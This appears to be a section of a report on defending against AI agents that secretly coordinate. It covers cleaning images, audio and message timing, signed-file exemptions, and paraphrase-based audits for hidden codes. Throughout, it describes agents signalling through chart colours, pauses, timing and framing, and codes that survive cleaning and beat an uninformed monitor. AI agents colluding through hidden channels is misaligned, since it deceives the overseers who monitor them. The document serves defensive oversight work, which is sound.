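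The safest way to clean the purchasing agent's chart is to discard the image and have a trusted program draw a new one from the checked order figures, with fixed colours, labels and bar order. This removes the colour signal, which would probably remain after rounding and regeneration. The agent can no longer improve the chart's design, for example by marking urgent parts in red, unless the company sets a rule for when to use red.

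### Cleaning audio

Metere's filter calculates the strength of each frequency in a recording, removes those outside the range of human hearing (20 to 20,000 Hz) and those that are very faint compared with the loudest, then converts the rest back into audio. It reduced a receiver's accuracy from 100% to 52.7% on hidden ultrasonic tones, and from 99.4% to 51.1% on faint tones within the range of hearing. The three-note chord in one example was unaffected, but speech and music contain many quiet sounds, so a company should listen for damage before using the same settings on them.

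This filter keeps audible pauses, pitch and emphasis, any of which the purchasing agent could use to signal the price range. Converting the call to text and having a standard voice read it out (re-synthesis) would remove them. It would also replace the speaker's voice and remove signs that a caller was joking, upset or uncertain, so it suits routine orders better than complaints or medical calls. Speech recognition errors could turn an order for fifteen parts into an order for fifty, so the company should confirm quantities separately. The agent can still signal through its choice of words, so the text needs cleaning too.

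### Fixing when messages arrive

Random delays make a timing signal noisier but don't remove it, because the receiver can average over many messages. Rounding the sending times also left about a fifth of the channel open in Metere's test. Sending messages at fixed intervals reduced the measured capacity to zero.

That test used a sender with a steady supply of messages. A sender that sometimes had nothing to send could leave an interval empty, and the receiver would notice. Choosing whether to send in each interval could carry up to 8,640 bits a day with ten-second intervals, or up to 24 bits a day with one-hour intervals. Filler messages can hide the gaps from an outside observer, but not from a receiver that can tell filler from real messages.

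Longer intervals also slow the agents' work. If messages are ready at random times, a ten-second interval delays each by about five seconds on average, and an hourly one by half an hour. An hourly schedule might be fine for purchase orders but would make live conversation impossible.

### Exempting trusted images and recordings

Cleaning every image and recording would damage many that are harmless. Metere therefore exempts files from trusted programs, such as the company's own chart or speech software. These programs attach a digital signature to each file, which covers the file's type and a fingerprint of its exact contents. When the filter starts, it loads a fixed list of the signing keys and file types it will accept. It passes a file unchanged if the signature is valid, the key and file type match the list, and the fingerprint matches the contents. It cleans all other files, so it doesn't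 need to classify unusual audio as music or data.

A signed chart can still carry the price signal if the purchasing agent chose its colours, because the signature only proves where the file came from. An attacker who controls the trusted program could also get any file signed until the program restarts and its key changes. The records of who started the program would help an investigator only after the leak.

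Cleaning can also erase useful hidden marks, such as the provenance watermarks in some AI-generated images and speech. Changing even one pixel will invalidate a digital signature over the original file. To preserve the file's history, the filter could check the watermark and signature before cleaning, then attach a note of the original source to the cleaned copy and sign both. It should keep the original in a secure archive for later investigation.

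### Using cleaning as a test

An auditor can use cleaned messages in the behavioural tests described earlier. If the sales agent's quotes match the price range less often after cleaning, even though the order figures and other visible content are unchanged, the discarded part was probably carrying the signal. The auditor can then clean the text, images and timing separately to see which change reduces the matches. The auditor should also clean all three at once, because agents that send the same signal in two places may keep coordinating when only one is cleaned.

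*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a test of this kind can work on written reasoning. Its "paraphrasability" score was consistently negative across paraphrasing settings for a model trained to use encoded reasoning.

But cleaning can change behaviour even when there is no hidden code. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that simple rule-based changes to the wording of test questions lowered the score of a team of Qwen3 agents from 22.9% to 20.4%, while a fuller rewrite by a language model raised a single Gemini agent's score from 33.1% to 35.8%. When Anwar and colleagues ran their heavy paraphraser on 2,000 loan summaries without a code, a model's accuracy fell from 69% to 66%. Correct rejections fell further, from 67% to 59%, because the new wording often left out high expenses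 and other reasons to reject a loan.

The auditor therefore needs a comparison group of agents that do the same task but have no secret to share. If cleaning lowers their performance by 3 percentage points and the suspected pair's by 12, about 9 points remain unexplained. A monitor that doesn't know the code should also read both the original and the cleaned messages. If it does worse with the cleaned ones, cleaning has probably removed legitimate content.

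An unchanged result doesn't prove that the messages contained no hidden code. In the loan experiment, the code based on presenting the facts favourably or unfavourably survived both paraphrasers completely. A test that measured only a drop in accuracy would have missed it, even though the receiver still did 30 percentage points better than the uninformed monitor after heavy paraphrasing. Too few rounds or a receiver that delays acting can also hide an effect, as in other behavioural tests.

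The same problem affects a test that Anthropic used on its Claude Opus 4.6 model in 2026. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the developers train one copy of a base model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on paraphrases of that reasoning, then compare how well the two copies perform. If they do equally well, the reasoning may have contained no hidden code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning.

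If agents coordinate just as well after their messages are cleaned, an auditor can learn more by planting known signals in copies of the original messages and cleaning those the same way. If a decoder can still read the planted signals, the test can't rule out that kind of channel. If the signals are unreadable, the agents probably aren't relying on the channels the auditor tested. They may still be using the visible content, another channel, or no messages at all.
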